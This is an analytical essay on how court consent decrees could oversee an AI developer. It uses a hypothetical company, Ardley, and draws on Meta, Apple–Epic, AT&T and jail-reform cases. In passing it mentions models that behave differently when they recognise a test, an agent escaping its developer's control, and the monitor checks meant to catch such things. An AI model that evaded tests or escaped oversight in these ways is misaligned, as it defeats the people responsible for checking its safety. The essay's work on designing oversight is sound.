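Swift (2026) reported in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that whistleblowers from Meta and others regarded the auditor as a key part of the August 2026 settlement over teenage users, though nobody thought the arrangement was perfect. The auditor will work with a committee of six attorneys general from both parties. It can examine the raw data behind Meta's figures, which Guidehouse could not. If it finds a failure, a correction plan is due within 90 days.

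Ninety days is reasonable when a daily time limit does not work on some phones. It would be far too long when a chatbot gives minors instructions for self-harm, so Clause B of Ardley's decree allows only 7 days in that case.

A larger weakness is that the auditor will make only five annual reports, while the judgment lasts ten years. Checking early makes some sense, because that is when Meta has to build the new features and is most likely to misread its duties, but Meta may rebuild those features after the auditor has gone. It is also unclear who would examine Meta's yearly explanations of missed targets for under-13 accounts from the sixth year on. The states could still investigate, but they would have to suspect something first.

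For an AI developer the gap would be worse, because the last models under a decree are likely to be the most capable and the least like those the parties had in mind. With a new model every four months, five annual reports would cover 15 of the 30 models in a ten-year decree, three at a time. A faulty model could be in use for months before the auditor arrived. Ardley's decree should therefore tie the monitor's work to releases, with a report on each new model for as long as the decree lasts. To reduce the burden later, the parties could let the monitor take smaller samples after several clean reports.

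### Why a New Mexico judge refused a monitor

New Mexico took Meta to trial instead of settling. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) followed a jury trial on deceptive practices and a second trial in May before the judge alone. *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that a Meta compliance executive testified on 15 May that a court-ordered monitor would slow the development of new child safety features.

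The executive had an obvious interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable if the company needs a monitor's approval for each change, because safety features would have to wait for approval too. The concern is much weaker if the monitor only tests and reports. Microsoft's committee discussed Vista for more than two years before its release, which left time to make changes without delaying it. Ardley's decree also lets the company tighten a safeguard first and test it afterward, so an urgent fix would not have to wait.

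Judge Bryan Biedscheid refused the monitor on 6 August because, he said, it would have too much power. He compared Meta's platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. According to PPC Land (2026), he objected that the state's monitor would go beyond measuring pollutants to decide which ones to test for, set the acceptable levels and make the owner manufacture a different product. He also rejected the state's proposed changes to Meta's algorithms as vague, and compared them to putting the factory into receivership.

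This objection helps anyone drafting a decree because it separates measuring from governing. Ardley's monitor would write new test conversations each year, but the decree would specify the harm, the limit and the remedy. A judge who shared Biedscheid's view would be more likely to impose such a monitor after a trial, and a company would have less to fear from accepting one.

New Mexico got reports written by Meta instead of a monitor. Meta must file them with the court each June and December for five years, and the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) describes them as public. Meta has to report a baseline rate for how much child sexual abuse material it detects and improve that rate by at least 5% over the five years, and it will measure both figures itself. An expert had told the court that Meta's existing enforcement reports measure its own detection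 performance, not how common the harm is. If Meta underestimated how much material it misses, its rate would look better, and there would be no independent monitor to catch the error.

*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta plans to appeal and that the five years will pause during an appeal if the company posts a bond. On 26 August, twenty days after the judge refused New Mexico a monitor, Meta consented to an auditor in the other states' case. But *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, was disappointed with that settlement because it lacked his state's direct ban on sexualized chatbot conversations with minors. New Mexico therefore has a stricter rule on chatbots than the other states but, unlike them, no independent auditor.

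### What monitors cost and how long they stay

The strongest evidence against monitors comes from American police departments. Oakland, California, accepted a settlement in 2003 that it expected to last about five years, but outsiders were still overseeing its police more than twenty years later. Maricopa County, Arizona, has paid its monitor tens of millions of dollars since 2014. Robert Warshaw has led the monitoring in both places. Critics argue that a monitor paid by the hour has little reason to declare the job finished.

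In September 2021 the U.S. Justice Department accepted part of this criticism. For later settlements with state and local governments, it promised to cap monitors' fees and to give monitors fixed terms, which a judge could renew only after reviewing their work. Nobody could be lead monitor in more than one place at a time. Within five years, the court would hold a hearing at which the local government could argue that it had done enough.

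Most of these limits would suit an AI decree, although the reason for the fee cap is weaker. A city pays its monitor from the same budget that funds its police and libraries. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would earn a monitor's fees of $20 million a year in about 45 minutes. A small developer would feel the cost more, but the parties could scale the monitor's work to the developer's number of users and releases.

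The five-year hearing needs more care. Two years of compliance probably means that a police department has changed its habits, but a developer's compliance shows that its recent models were safe enough, which is weaker evidence that the next one will be.

### What an AI monitor would need

Microsoft's committee could study source code, but reading a model's weights reveals little, so an AI monitor has to run the model. The monitor needs each new model early enough to finish the release test. For the weapons limit in Clause C, it also needs a version with the safeguards switched off.

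The monitor then has to make sure that Ardley releases the tested model. A computer can reduce a file of weights to a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters a single number. The monitor could record the hash during the test and compare it, on unannounced days, with the hash of the model in use. It would also have to check the filters and their thresholds, since Ardley could weaken Wren's protection without changing the weights.

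The monitor could use training records to learn things that tests cannot show, such as whether Ardley had trained the new model on the test conversations. The monitor would have to search the training data itself, on computers that Ardley cannot watch, because giving Ardley a list of the conversations to search for would reveal the test questions. If the decree relies on descent, the monitor could also use these records to determine whether the new model descends from an earlier one.

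If the decree covers models in development, the monitor also needs to see how the company uses them internally. A monitor that saw only finished products would have learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the news. The decree could require Ardley to give the monitor its records of what its agents do and to report any agent's escape within 24 hours. Confidential contact with staff would be especially valuable, because the engineers running a test will usually know first that something went wrong.

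The monitor would need graders, engineers to run the models, and security specialists to protect them. Each release test would take about 28 working weeks of grading, so three new models a year would occupy nearly two full-time graders. If Ardley updated Wren every week and each update needed the full test, the monitor would need about 32 graders. AI graders could do much of this work, but it would be awkward to use Ardley's own models.

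Keeping a copy of the weights in the monitor's office would give thieves a second place to steal them from, probably one with weaker defenses. Microsoft's arrangement offers a good solution, since the committee worked on the company's campus and signed its confidentiality agreement. Ardley could provide a locked room with computers that have no outside connection. Its engineers would load the model and then lose access. This would protect the weights from outsiders and keep the monitor's questions private from Ardley.

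### Are there enough qualified auditors?

A shortage of suitable people could undermine all of this, and AI companies will soon test whether there are enough. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord with the White House. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so each company has to choose an auditor before it knows those standards.

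Enough firms can probably check whether a company follows its own procedures. Accounting and consulting firms do similar work for banks, and Guidehouse learned to verify a complicated advertising formula. Testing what a frontier model can do, or whether it behaves differently when it recognizes a test, requires much rarer skills. Most people who have them work for the developers, and the independent groups are small. METR is among the most experienced of these groups, yet it relied on Anthropic's own report when it reviewed the company's case on misalignment.

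Strict independence rules would further shrink the supply of monitors. Nobody could join Microsoft's committee within a year of working for Microsoft or a competitor, and members could do no other work for those companies for two years afterward. An AI researcher who gave up two years of industry pay to serve as a monitor would expect a lot of money in return. Applied to firms, the same rule would disqualify any auditor hired by one of the six companies this month from monitoring another. The Justice Department's limit of one lead monitorship at a time would also reduce the supply.

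Both sides could agree to waive the Microsoft rule. With a similar exception, the parties to an AI decree could accept a monitor that had tested a competitor's models for safety, and still exclude anyone who had helped a competitor build or sell them. If the post is vacant when a new model is ready, the decree should keep the old model in service until a monitor has tested the new one. If Ardley could test the new model itself during a vacancy, it would gain from every delay in agreeing on a monitor. The decree should also let the judge appoint one if the parties have not agreed within 30 days.

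## Enforcing the decree when a new model falls short

Suppose Ardley releases Wren 5, the model with a new architecture, after it passes the release test. The old filter read Wren 4's internal activity, so Ardley has built a new one. Some months later, the monitor adds longer conversations to the test in its yearly update, because teenagers now talk to Wren for an hour at a time. Wren 5 gives instructions for self-harm in 48 of 8,000 conversations, or 6 in every 1,000, three times the limit in Clause A. Ardley's engineers need three months to improve the filter, and Ardley wants to keep minors on Wren 5 in the meantime.

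### From notice to a hearing

The monitor sends its results to Ardley and the state, which starts the 7 days that Clause B allows for restoring the earlier level of protection. Ardley could do that quickly by moving minors back to Wren 4, which the decree requires it to keep in working order. Many decrees add a period of talks before anyone may go to court. Meta's housing decree required at least 60 days, about half the time a model is in use if its developer replaces it every four months. Ardley's decree should let the talks take place during the 7 days, not after them.

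If minors are still using Wren 5 on the eighth day, the state can ask the judge to order Ardley to show why it is not in contempt. In federal court, the state has to prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the balance of probabilities in ordinary civil suits and proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal trials. In its 2025 ruling against Apple, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, described civil contempt as disobeying "a specific and definite order" by failing to take all reasonable steps to comply. Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) reprints the ruling.

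The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the monitor's test. If Wren 5 failed at the limit of 2 times in 1,000, a test of 8,000 conversations would produce about 16 failures, and the chance of seeing 48 or more would be far below one in a million. Had the monitor run only 1,000 conversations and found 4 failures, the measured rate would be twice the limit, but a model at the limit would produce at least that many failures about one time in seven. A judge would be unlikely to find that evidence clear and convincing.

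Ardley might object that the monitor made the test harder by lengthening the conversations. The state could answer that Wren 4 failed only 8 of the same 8,000 conversations. Ardley might also argue that it cannot fix the filter any sooner. Courts excuse a party that cannot comply, but Ardley can comply by moving minors back to Wren 4. The parties can shorten these arguments by agreeing in the decree that the monitor's grades stand unless Ardley proves them wrong.

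The states are suing OpenAI in state courts, which have their own rules. California treats contempt as nearly criminal, so the state would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and the fine is at most $1,000 for each act. A separate statute allows a penalty of up to $6,000 a day against a company that intentionally keeps violating an order under the unfair competition law. Both sums are small for a large developer, so a decree in a California court would depend heavily on penalties the parties had agreed in advance.

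### When the wording leaves room for doubt

Ardley is in a weak position because Clause A is specific and the decree covers any model that answers Wren's users. If the decree had required Ardley only to keep "Wren 4 and its successors" safe for minors, and Ardley had called its new model Kite, the rules for reading decrees would favor Ardley.

Courts interpret a consent decree by the text within its "four corners", not by what one side hoped to achieve. The rule comes from *United States v. Armour* (1971). In 1920 the largest American meatpackers, including Armour, accepted a decree that barred them from the grocery business and from owning any part of a company in it. Some fifty years later the bus company Greyhound, whose subsidiaries ran restaurants and workplace canteens, bought control of Armour. The government argued that this brought back the combination it had sued to prevent.

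The U.S. Supreme Court let the purchase stand by four votes to three. The decree's ban on Armour owning a food retailer did not prevent a food retailer from owning Armour. The majority noted that the clause on the packers' controlling shareholders left out their "successors and assigns", although another clause used those words. The government could have asked for a change to the decree or brought a new antitrust case, but had done neither.

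A general clause about the decree's purposes does not fill such a gap. Memphis had agreed to a decree on hiring and promoting Black firefighters. The decree let the judge issue later orders to "effectuate the purposes of this decree". When the city planned layoffs, the judge forbade any that would reduce the proportion of Black employees. The order's supporters argued that the city had agreed in advance to whatever served the decree's purposes. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected that argument because the decree never mentioned layoffs (ruling printed in Education Week, 1985).

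The Supreme Court had relaxed the rule somewhat in *United States v. ITT Continental Baking* (1975). The bakery company had accepted an FTC order against "acquiring" other companies and then acquired some. The government asked for $1,000 a day on each count, but the trial judge treated each purchase as a single finished act and imposed $5,000 for each of two. The Court held that "acquiring" included keeping what the company had bought, so the penalties ran daily. It allowed judges interpreting a decree to consider the circumstances in which the parties made it, any technical meaning its words had for them, and documents it expressly incorporates. The dissenting justices objected that *Armour* had ruled out this search for a decree's purpose.

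The choice of verb could make a similar difference to Ardley. If the decree forbids "releasing" a failing model, Ardley can argue that the release was a single act, whereas Clause A forbids "offering" one, so each day Ardley offers the model counts as a violation.

A judge who agrees with the state's reading of the decree may still be unable to punish Ardley for having read it differently. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a man lost a business dispute in Oregon state court after a bankruptcy court had freed him from his earlier debts. The state court ordered him to pay attorney's fees, and he argued that collecting them violated the bankruptcy court's order (Willamette Law Online, *Taggart v. Lorenzen, Executor of the Estate Of Brown*, 2019). The Supreme Court held unanimously that a creditor is in contempt only if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred what it did (SCOTUSblog,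 *Taggart v. Lorenzen*, 2019). The justices drew this test from the general law of civil contempt. A sincere but unreasonable reading is usually no defense, though good faith can reduce the sanction and bad faith can justify one (Justia, *Taggart v. Lorenzen*, 2019).

Ardley would argue that a successor to Wren 4 must be built from it, and that Kite has different weights, design and name. The state would argue that a successor is whatever does the old model's job. The judge might well agree with the state and order Ardley to treat Kite as covered from then on. But if Ardley's reading was reasonable, Ardley would owe nothing for the months before the ruling. By then it might have replaced Kite and could make the same argument about the next model. The patent-law test for redesigned products would not help much without an earlier finding about Wren 4.

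As suggested earlier, requiring Ardley to treat a model as covered until the judge resolves any doubt about its status would prevent this. Ardley's doubt about whether Kite was a successor would no longer excuse it, because that doubt would trigger the duty.

*Enforcement of Antitrust Consent Decrees by Contempt Proceedings and Civil Actions* criticized courts for reading decrees so much like contracts, warned that this threatened to make the decrees useless, and called for stiffer penalties. But the majority in *Armour* had a good reason for its rule. A company that signs a decree gives up its right to a trial in return for specific wording, and it would be unfair to hold the company to anything else.

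### How Apple allowed the links and defeated them

Apple's dispute with Epic Games, which makes the game *Fortnite*, is the closest recent case of a technology company following an order's wording while defeating its purpose. Apple typically takes 30% of what users pay for digital goods inside iPhone apps, and it used to forbid developers from directing users to other ways of paying. Epic sued in 2020. After a trial in 2021, Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who later signed Meta's consent judgment on teenagers, rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims but found that this restriction broke California's unfair competition law. Her 75-word order barred Apple from prohibiting "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that direct customers to other ways of paying. It took effect in January 2024, after the appeals ended.

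Apple then allowed the links and charged a 27% commission on what users bought through them within seven days. On a $10 purchase inside an app, Apple kept $3 and the developer got $7. On a $10 purchase through a link, Apple took $2.70 and the developer also had to pay for processing the payment. Apple knew that processing would usually cost more than the 30 cents the developer saved on commission, leaving the developer with less than $7.

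Apple also restricted the links themselves. Developers could use only five templates, and their "buttons" could not have a visible shape. Links could not appear on the pages where users bought things through Apple. Anyone who followed a link first saw a warning, and Apple's staff had discussed how to make it "scarier". Apple had estimated how many customers would have to give up partway before links stopped being worthwhile for developers. The judge found no evidence that any developer had sent customers to its own payment system on these terms.

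She held Apple in contempt on 30 April 2025. Apple had claimed that its plan complied with the order, and its real reasons became clear only after she made it hand over internal documents, many of which it had tried to withhold as privileged. She barred Apple from charging any commission on purchases outside an app and referred the company and one of its officers for criminal investigation. More than thirteen months had passed since Epic asked her to enforce the order, long enough for Ardley to replace its main model three times.

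The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding on 11 December 2025. It accepted that the order's text "does not address commissions at all", but held that a company can be in contempt for violating an order's spirit. Otherwise, a company could invent a new scheme each time a judge banned the last. In the court's view, a commission so high that no sensible developer would use the links amounted to a ban. It also found that the invisible buttons and fixed templates violated the order's text.

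The Ninth Circuit had used this approach before, in a case about anti-whaling activists whom it had ordered to stay 500 yards from whaling ships. The activists transferred assets to another organization, which carried on the campaign, and the court held them in contempt in 2014. Paying a hosting firm to run a model that Ardley could not offer itself would be similar.

Apple told the U.S. Supreme Court that four other federal appeals courts would have decided its case differently. Of the cases it cited, *Hornbeck v. Salazar* (2013) is the most relevant to successor models. A judge had blocked the Interior Department's ban on some offshore drilling, and the department promptly issued another with the same scope and substance. The Fifth Circuit, one of those four courts, found no contempt because the new ban did not violate the order as the judge had written it. A developer whose decree named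 only Wren 4 could likewise argue that Wren 5 did not violate the decree as written.

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear Apple's case in March 2026, and none of its judges called for a vote, according to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026). On 30 June the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide whether violating an order's spirit can be contempt. Justice Elena Kagan declined in August to pause the lower-court proceedings, and the justices will hear the case on 11 January 2027. The Court's docket also lists a brief from the federal government supporting neither side and another from 32 states and the District of Columbia.

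If Apple wins, it will probably remain in contempt over the buttons and templates, since those violated the order's wording. Future plaintiffs would have to ask a court to change an order before they could stop conduct it did not mention. Epic Games' *Opposition to Request for Administrative Stay* (2026) argued that the trial judge could change this order even without a contempt finding, but that would not punish Apple for what it had already done.

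A victory for Epic would give only limited help to a state enforcing a consent decree. Gonzalez Rogers interpreted her order in light of her trial findings, but a consent decree usually has no findings behind it and no purpose of its own unless the parties write one in. State courts could also keep their own rules on contempt. A limit on the measured failure rate avoids the dispute, because a model that fails in 6 of every 1,000 conversations violates the letter of a clause that permits 2.

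### What a judge can do about it

A civil sanction either compensates the victim of a breach or pressures the company to comply, and the company must be able to end the pressure by complying. A sanction that punishes a past breach is criminal, and the company is then entitled to the protections of a criminal trial. The Ninth Circuit reversed the ban on all Apple's commissions because it would have continued even if Apple had proposed a reasonable one. It said the judge could instead have banned commissions until Apple proposed a reasonable one and she approved it. Similarly, a judge would probably go too far by permanently forbidding Ardley to serve minors, but she could forbid it until Ardley had a model that passed the test.

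The U.S. Supreme Court limited fines for breaking complicated orders in *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994). A Virginia judge had issued detailed rules for a striking miners' union and announced fines of $100,000 for each future violent breach and $20,000 for each nonviolent one. The fines grew to more than $64 million. The justices threw out the $52 million that the union still owed to the state and two counties. They held that such large fines for widespread breaches of a complex order, committed outside the courtroom, were criminal and required a jury trial, even though the judge had announced the amounts beforehand.

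A judge who set a fine for every failing model that Ardley released would run into the same problem, since the duties are complex and Ardley cannot undo a release that has already happened. She would be on firmer ground with a fine that started after the contempt finding and grew each day until Ardley moved minors off Wren 5. The possible sanctions compare as follows:

| Sanction | When it is available | Effect on later models |
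|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Someone can prove a loss from the breach | Little, unless the sums are large |
| Daily fine | After contempt, until the company complies | Stops once the current model complies |
| Penalty agreed in advance | Whenever the event named in the decree occurs | Applies to every failing release |
| Longer term | By court order, or automatically if the decree provides for it | Brings more models under supervision |
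| Withdrawal of the model | By court order, or under a clause like B | Removes only the failing model |
| Receiver | After repeated defiance, as at Rikers Island | Controls releases until the judge ends it |

Compensation is a poor remedy in Ardley's case. The state has lost little money, and the injured children and their families are not parties to the decree, so they usually cannot enforce it and would have to sue separately. The Ninth Circuit similarly doubted that any sum could compensate Epic, because nobody could count the sales Apple had prevented.

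Agreed penalties avoid most of the *Bagwell* problem because the company accepted them as part of the bargain, and courts usually enforce them on that basis. American environmental decrees routinely include them. The state has to prove only that the event triggering the penalty happened, not that the company was in contempt. The parties should add that paying does not excuse a breach, or Ardley could treat the penalty as a fee for permission to breach.

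A judge could appoint someone with narrower power than a receiver for the whole company, such as control over which model minors use. That person would face a difficult decision if engineers wanted to replace a flawed model with one that was better in most ways but worse in one.

### Penalties against the money from a release

To set a penalty, the parties have to estimate how much Ardley would gain from a breach. Suppose keeping minors on Wren 5 is worth $3 million a month to Ardley, half from extra subscriptions from families and half from saving the cost of running Wren 4 just for minors. That is about $100,000 a day, or $12 million if Ardley ignores the notice for 120 days after the cure period ends.

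| Penalty | Total after 120 days | Share of Ardley's gain |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum of $6,000 a day | $720,000 | 6% |
| $1 million for the whole breach, a sum Live Nation accepted for each violation | $1 million | 8% |
| $100,000 a day | $12 million | 100% |
| $200,000 a day | $24 million | 200% |

A penalty of $100,000 a day looks sufficient only if Ardley expects to pay it for every breach. If the monitor catches half of all breaches, Ardley would pay $6 million on average for a gain of $12 million. The penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of paying, which here is $24 million. If the state also loses one in five of the cases it brings over the breaches the monitor catches, the chance of paying falls to 40% and the figure rises to $30 million, or $250,000 a day.

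The penalties should rise with Ardley's revenue, since an amount that is significant today might be trivial after several years of growth. But overly severe penalties could make a cautious developer hold back a safer model for fear of a bad test result. Clause B limits that risk by exempting Ardley from penalties if it took reasonable care and restored the protection within 7 days.

### Taking back a model that people use

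A judge will hesitate to withdraw a model that millions of people and many businesses depend on. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Former Antitrust Enforcers Brief to the 9th Circuit*, written in support of Apple, cited an earlier appeals ruling that contempt sanctions should not unduly harm broad public interests. The concern is fair, but only 3 million of Ardley's 40 million users have to change models, and they can use Wren 4 instead. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o after the flattering update.

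That works only if Ardley has enough computers to run Wren 4 for 3 million people, which a stored copy of the weights does not guarantee. The decree should require Ardley to keep that capacity until the monitor has checked the new model in live use for some months. Businesses that built their products on Wren 5 may need longer than 7 days to change over, so the decree could give them a fixed period in which they may serve only adults.

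Courts have made companies give up what they gained by violating an order. OpenJurist's *United States v. Beatrice Foods Co* describes how a trial court penalized a food company for purchases that violated an FTC order and ordered it to sell what it had bought. Ardley could give up Wren 5 in much the same way if no one else held the weights.

Ardley could not recall a model's weights after publishing them. A judge could order it to take down its copy, ask hosting sites to remove theirs and publish a corrected version, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. The judge's power to fine would also be weaker, because Ardley could not stop a daily fine by recalling the weights. The fine would therefore look like punishment for a finished act and might require a criminal trial. The parties should agree on a large penalty for any publication that breaks the decree and,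 more importantly, require the monitor's approval before Ardley publishes any weights.

When a model is in a public product, users, rivals or journalists may notice a breach before the monitor does. If Ardley uses a failing model only inside the company, perhaps to write code or run experiments, nobody outside can see it. The people most likely to notice are Ardley's own engineers, who may fear for their jobs, and the monitor, who depends on Ardley's records.

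Apple's case suggests that a lot can depend on a company's records, since its internal documents showed why it had designed the links as it did. An AI decree could require Ardley to keep automatic logs of every covered model it runs, including those in testing, and let the judge presume a breach on any day for which the logs are missing. Ardley could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that a power failure had destroyed the logs. Without the presumption, a developer that had broken the decree might do better by losing the evidence than by handing it over.

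## Changing the decree, and ending it

If Wren 5 fails its test, Ardley can repair it, move minors back to Wren 4, or ask the judge to relax the limit. The state may want changes too, for example if a later model can harm teenagers in a way nobody considered when the parties signed. In federal court, either side would rely on Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge release a party from a judgment if "applying it prospectively is no longer equitable", meaning it would be unfair to keep enforcing the judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court has changed its standard for how much must happen before a judge may do so.

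### From "grievous wrong" to a flexible test

The 1920 decree against the meatpackers, which the justices read literally in the Armour case, had already led to a ruling on how decrees can change. The decree barred the packers from dealing in 114 foods outside the meat business. In 1930 two packers, Swift and Armour, argued that the rise of chain stores had transformed the grocery trade, and the trial court let them sell groceries wholesale.

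The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1932. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a court can always change an order that governs future conduct, even if the parties agreed to it. But the reasons for the ban still applied. Swift and Armour each sold more than $1 billion of goods a year, while their thirteen chief competitors together sold $407 million. The two companies could still add groceries to their refrigerated railcars at almost no extra cost and undercut smaller firms. Cardozo would relax the ban only on "a clear showing of grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions".

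In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp.* (1968), the government wanted the change. In 1953, after a trial, a judge had found that United Shoe monopolized the market for shoemaking machines. The government asked him to split the company into three, but he chose milder terms, such as making United sell machines that it had only leased before. He also told both sides to report on the results after ten years. In 1965 the government reported that United still dominated the market and asked the trial court to split the company in two. The court refused, citing Cardozo's test.

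The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Swift and Armour had wanted to escape their decree, whereas the government wanted United's decree to achieve its purpose. Justice Abe Fortas wrote, "A decade is enough." The ruling is less useful to a plaintiff with a consent decree. Fortas based the court's duty to act on its finding of an illegal monopoly, and a consent decree usually contains no such finding.

Courts have sometimes tightened consent decrees too. In 1938 Chrysler agreed not to own a finance company, on condition that the government obtained a similar order against General Motors by the start of 1941. The government missed the deadline, the trial court extended it, and in 1942 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the extension because it served the decree's basic purpose. The case is relevant to any decree that, like Meta's, makes some duties depend on what competitors accept.

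The modern test comes from a case about a Boston jail. Inmates awaiting trial sued Suffolk County in 1971 over conditions in a jail built in 1848. After a judge found the conditions unconstitutional, the county signed a decree in 1979 to build a new jail with 309 single cells. The plan relied on a forecast that the number of male prisoners would fall from 245 to 226. The number rose instead, and the county had not started building by 1984. In 1989, during construction of a larger version, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The judge applied Cardozo's test and refused.

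In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this standard was too strict for decrees that reform public institutions, which last for years and affect the public. Under the Court's test, a party that wants a change must first prove that the facts or the law have changed significantly. The judge then asks whether the proposed modification is "suitably tailored" to that change. New facts can qualify if they make compliance much more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing it would harm the public. Inconvenience is not enough, and a judge should not cut the decree back to the legal minimum when modifying it.

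The sheriff still lost when the case returned to the trial judge, who found that double-bunking was not suitably tailored to the change, according to the later appeal, *Inmates of Suffolk County Jail v. Rufo*. A defendant can therefore get a fair hearing under a flexible test without winning a weaker decree.

*Horne v. Flores* (2009) made it easier for governments to end such orders. Families in Nogales, Arizona, had sued over the teaching of children who were learning English. In 2000 the trial court ruled that the state's extra funding for these children was arbitrary. The state had not fixed the funding by December 2005, so the court held the state in contempt and set daily fines that would rise from $500,000 to $2 million. The legislature increased the funding in 2006, but the courts found the increase inadequate.

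The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the lower courts had focused too much on the funding and should have asked whether Arizona was now obeying federal law by other means, such as smaller classes and a new teaching method. The majority wrote that if a "durable remedy" is in place, continuing to enforce the order is "not only unnecessary, but improper".

These rulings concerned a public jail and public schools. *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (Goldfarb, 1997) describes how lower courts disagreed about whether *Rufo* also covered private companies. In 1994 the judge overseeing the decree that had broken up the AT&T telephone company "reluctantly" concluded that it did (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1994). AT&T met the test and won a limited exception for its cellular business. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit adopted *Rufo* for every request of this kind, so a federal judge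 in California would probably apply it to Ardley. California's own courts follow a statute that lets them change an injunction if the facts or the law have materially changed, or if "the ends of justice" would be served. That wording gives both Ardley and the state more room to argue.

### A change that everyone expected

Under an exception in *Rufo*, a judge should not ordinarily relax a decree because of events that the party "actually" anticipated when it signed. A party that seeks relief on that basis has to meet a "heavy burden" by showing that it signed in good faith, made a reasonable effort to comply and still deserves relief. The exception is important for AI because any developer that signs a decree knows it will replace its models. If Ardley asked to drop its release test because Wren 4 no longer existed, the state could answer that Ardley had always planned to retire Wren 4.

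What the parties wrote at signing can settle what they anticipated. In Boston, the forecast of a falling prison population helped the sheriff because it suggested that neither side had expected the rise. Ardley's decree could open with a statement that the parties expect Ardley to replace Wren's models several times a year, which would have the opposite effect.

Such a statement would not cover everything. Suppose Ardley began updating Wren every day. Running the full release test each time would take about 220 full-time graders, instead of the roughly two needed for three new models a year. Ardley could fairly say that nobody had expected this and that compliance had become much more onerous. The state could reply that Ardley chose to update daily, whereas the sheriff did not choose how many people the courts sent to his jail. If the judge accepted Ardley's argument, a suitably tailored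 change might be a full test every week and a short check every day, whereas abolishing the test would go well beyond what the problem required.

The statement could also work against the state. Suppose Wren 7 can hold long voice conversations and persuades some teenagers to hide their distress from their parents. The state asks for a new limit, and Ardley answers that the state accepted the existing limits even though it stated in the decree that it expected new abilities. The judge might agree, because *Rufo*'s rule about anticipated events applies to any party that wants a change. *United Shoe* would help the state only if the decree contained a clear purpose that its terms had failed to achieve.

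The parties can avoid this problem by writing their own procedure for updating the decree, with its own standard of proof, as the parties to AT&T's decree did.

### AT&T's waivers

The AT&T decree split the Bell telephone system at the start of 1984. Seven new regional companies took over local telephone service, where they had monopolies. The decree barred them from long-distance service, telephone equipment manufacturing, information services and most other businesses, because they could have used their control of local lines to hurt rivals. A regional company could get a waiver if it showed that there was "no substantial possibility" that it could use its local monopoly to impede competition in the new market. It did not have to prove that anything unforeseen had happened.

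The Justice Department reviewed each waiver request and Judge Harold Greene decided it. In one 1984 ruling he ruled on thirteen petitions. The companies soon began looking for ways to avoid asking, and Greene (1986), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co*, considered several motions arguing that the decree already allowed a wide range of services without a waiver. In 1987, after a review the department had promised every three years, he stopped requiring waivers for businesses outside telecommunications but kept the main bans.

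Waivers became slow to obtain. For example, the regional companies asked to carry their cellular customers' long-distance calls. The Justice Department supported the request with conditions in July 1994, while the long-distance companies opposed it. Greene (1995), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, ruled on the request the next year, and the appeals court scheduled argument for January 1996, according to the Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the United States as Cross-Appellant*. The question was still open eighteen months after the department's response. Congress ended the matter in February 1996 by replacing the decree with a statute that gave such decisions to the Federal Communications Commission.

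Rubin and Dezhbakhsh (1995), in *Costs of delay and rent-seeking under the modification of final judgment*, found that the department and the court ultimately approved most requests. They argued that even if every decision was correct, the delays cost far more than any reasonable estimate of the benefits. Their conclusion is plausible for new telephone services, but such an estimate can easily miss harmful plans that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal.

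A developer on a four-month cycle would have released four more models during those eighteen months. But most of Ardley's requests would be easier to decide than AT&T's. Greene had to predict how a monopolist would behave in a market it had not entered, with its rivals arguing on the other side. The monitor can run a test to see whether a new Wren passes, so the judge would be needed only for disputes about the test itself.

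### Three other ways to keep a decree current

Scheduled reviews guarantee that someone looks at the decree again. United Shoe's review came after ten years and AT&T's after three. Both intervals are too long for Ardley, and an outdated term stays in force between reviews.

The parties can also put technical details in an annex that they may amend without a court order. In the Boston jail case, the 1979 decree had absorbed the architects' whole plan, so any change to the plan technically required a change to a court order. The 1985 version exempted certain changes. The U.S. Supreme Court said that parties could avoid the problem by not entering an overly detailed decree, and that a party need not meet the full *Rufo* test to change minor details such as the color of the paint. In Ardley's case, the test conversations, the grading guide and the list of new abilities to test belong in an annex.

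An annex works only while both sides agree. Courts are used to joint requests to change a decree. According to the Justice Department's *Memorandum of Plaintiff United States in Support of Joint Motion* (2011), in December 2008 a court modified a 1999 decree about the merger of the telephone companies Bell Atlantic and GTE, and in April 2011 the government and the companies jointly asked for another change. But a developer content with an outdated test has no reason to agree to a harder one.

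A decree can tighten automatically, without anyone's later consent, if the parties agree on a formula in advance. Meta's targets for housing ads rose in three stages, and Clause C in Ardley's decree would lower the permitted failure rate as models become more capable. But a formula adjusts only what the parties thought to measure, and Meta's targets stopped rising after less than a year.

| Procedure | Who decides | Main weakness |
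|---|---|---|
| Waiver, as with AT&T | The judge, after the government's review | A slow queue |
| Scheduled review, as with United Shoe | The judge | Outdated terms stay in force between reviews |
| Annex, as with the Boston jail's plan | The parties | Either side can refuse |
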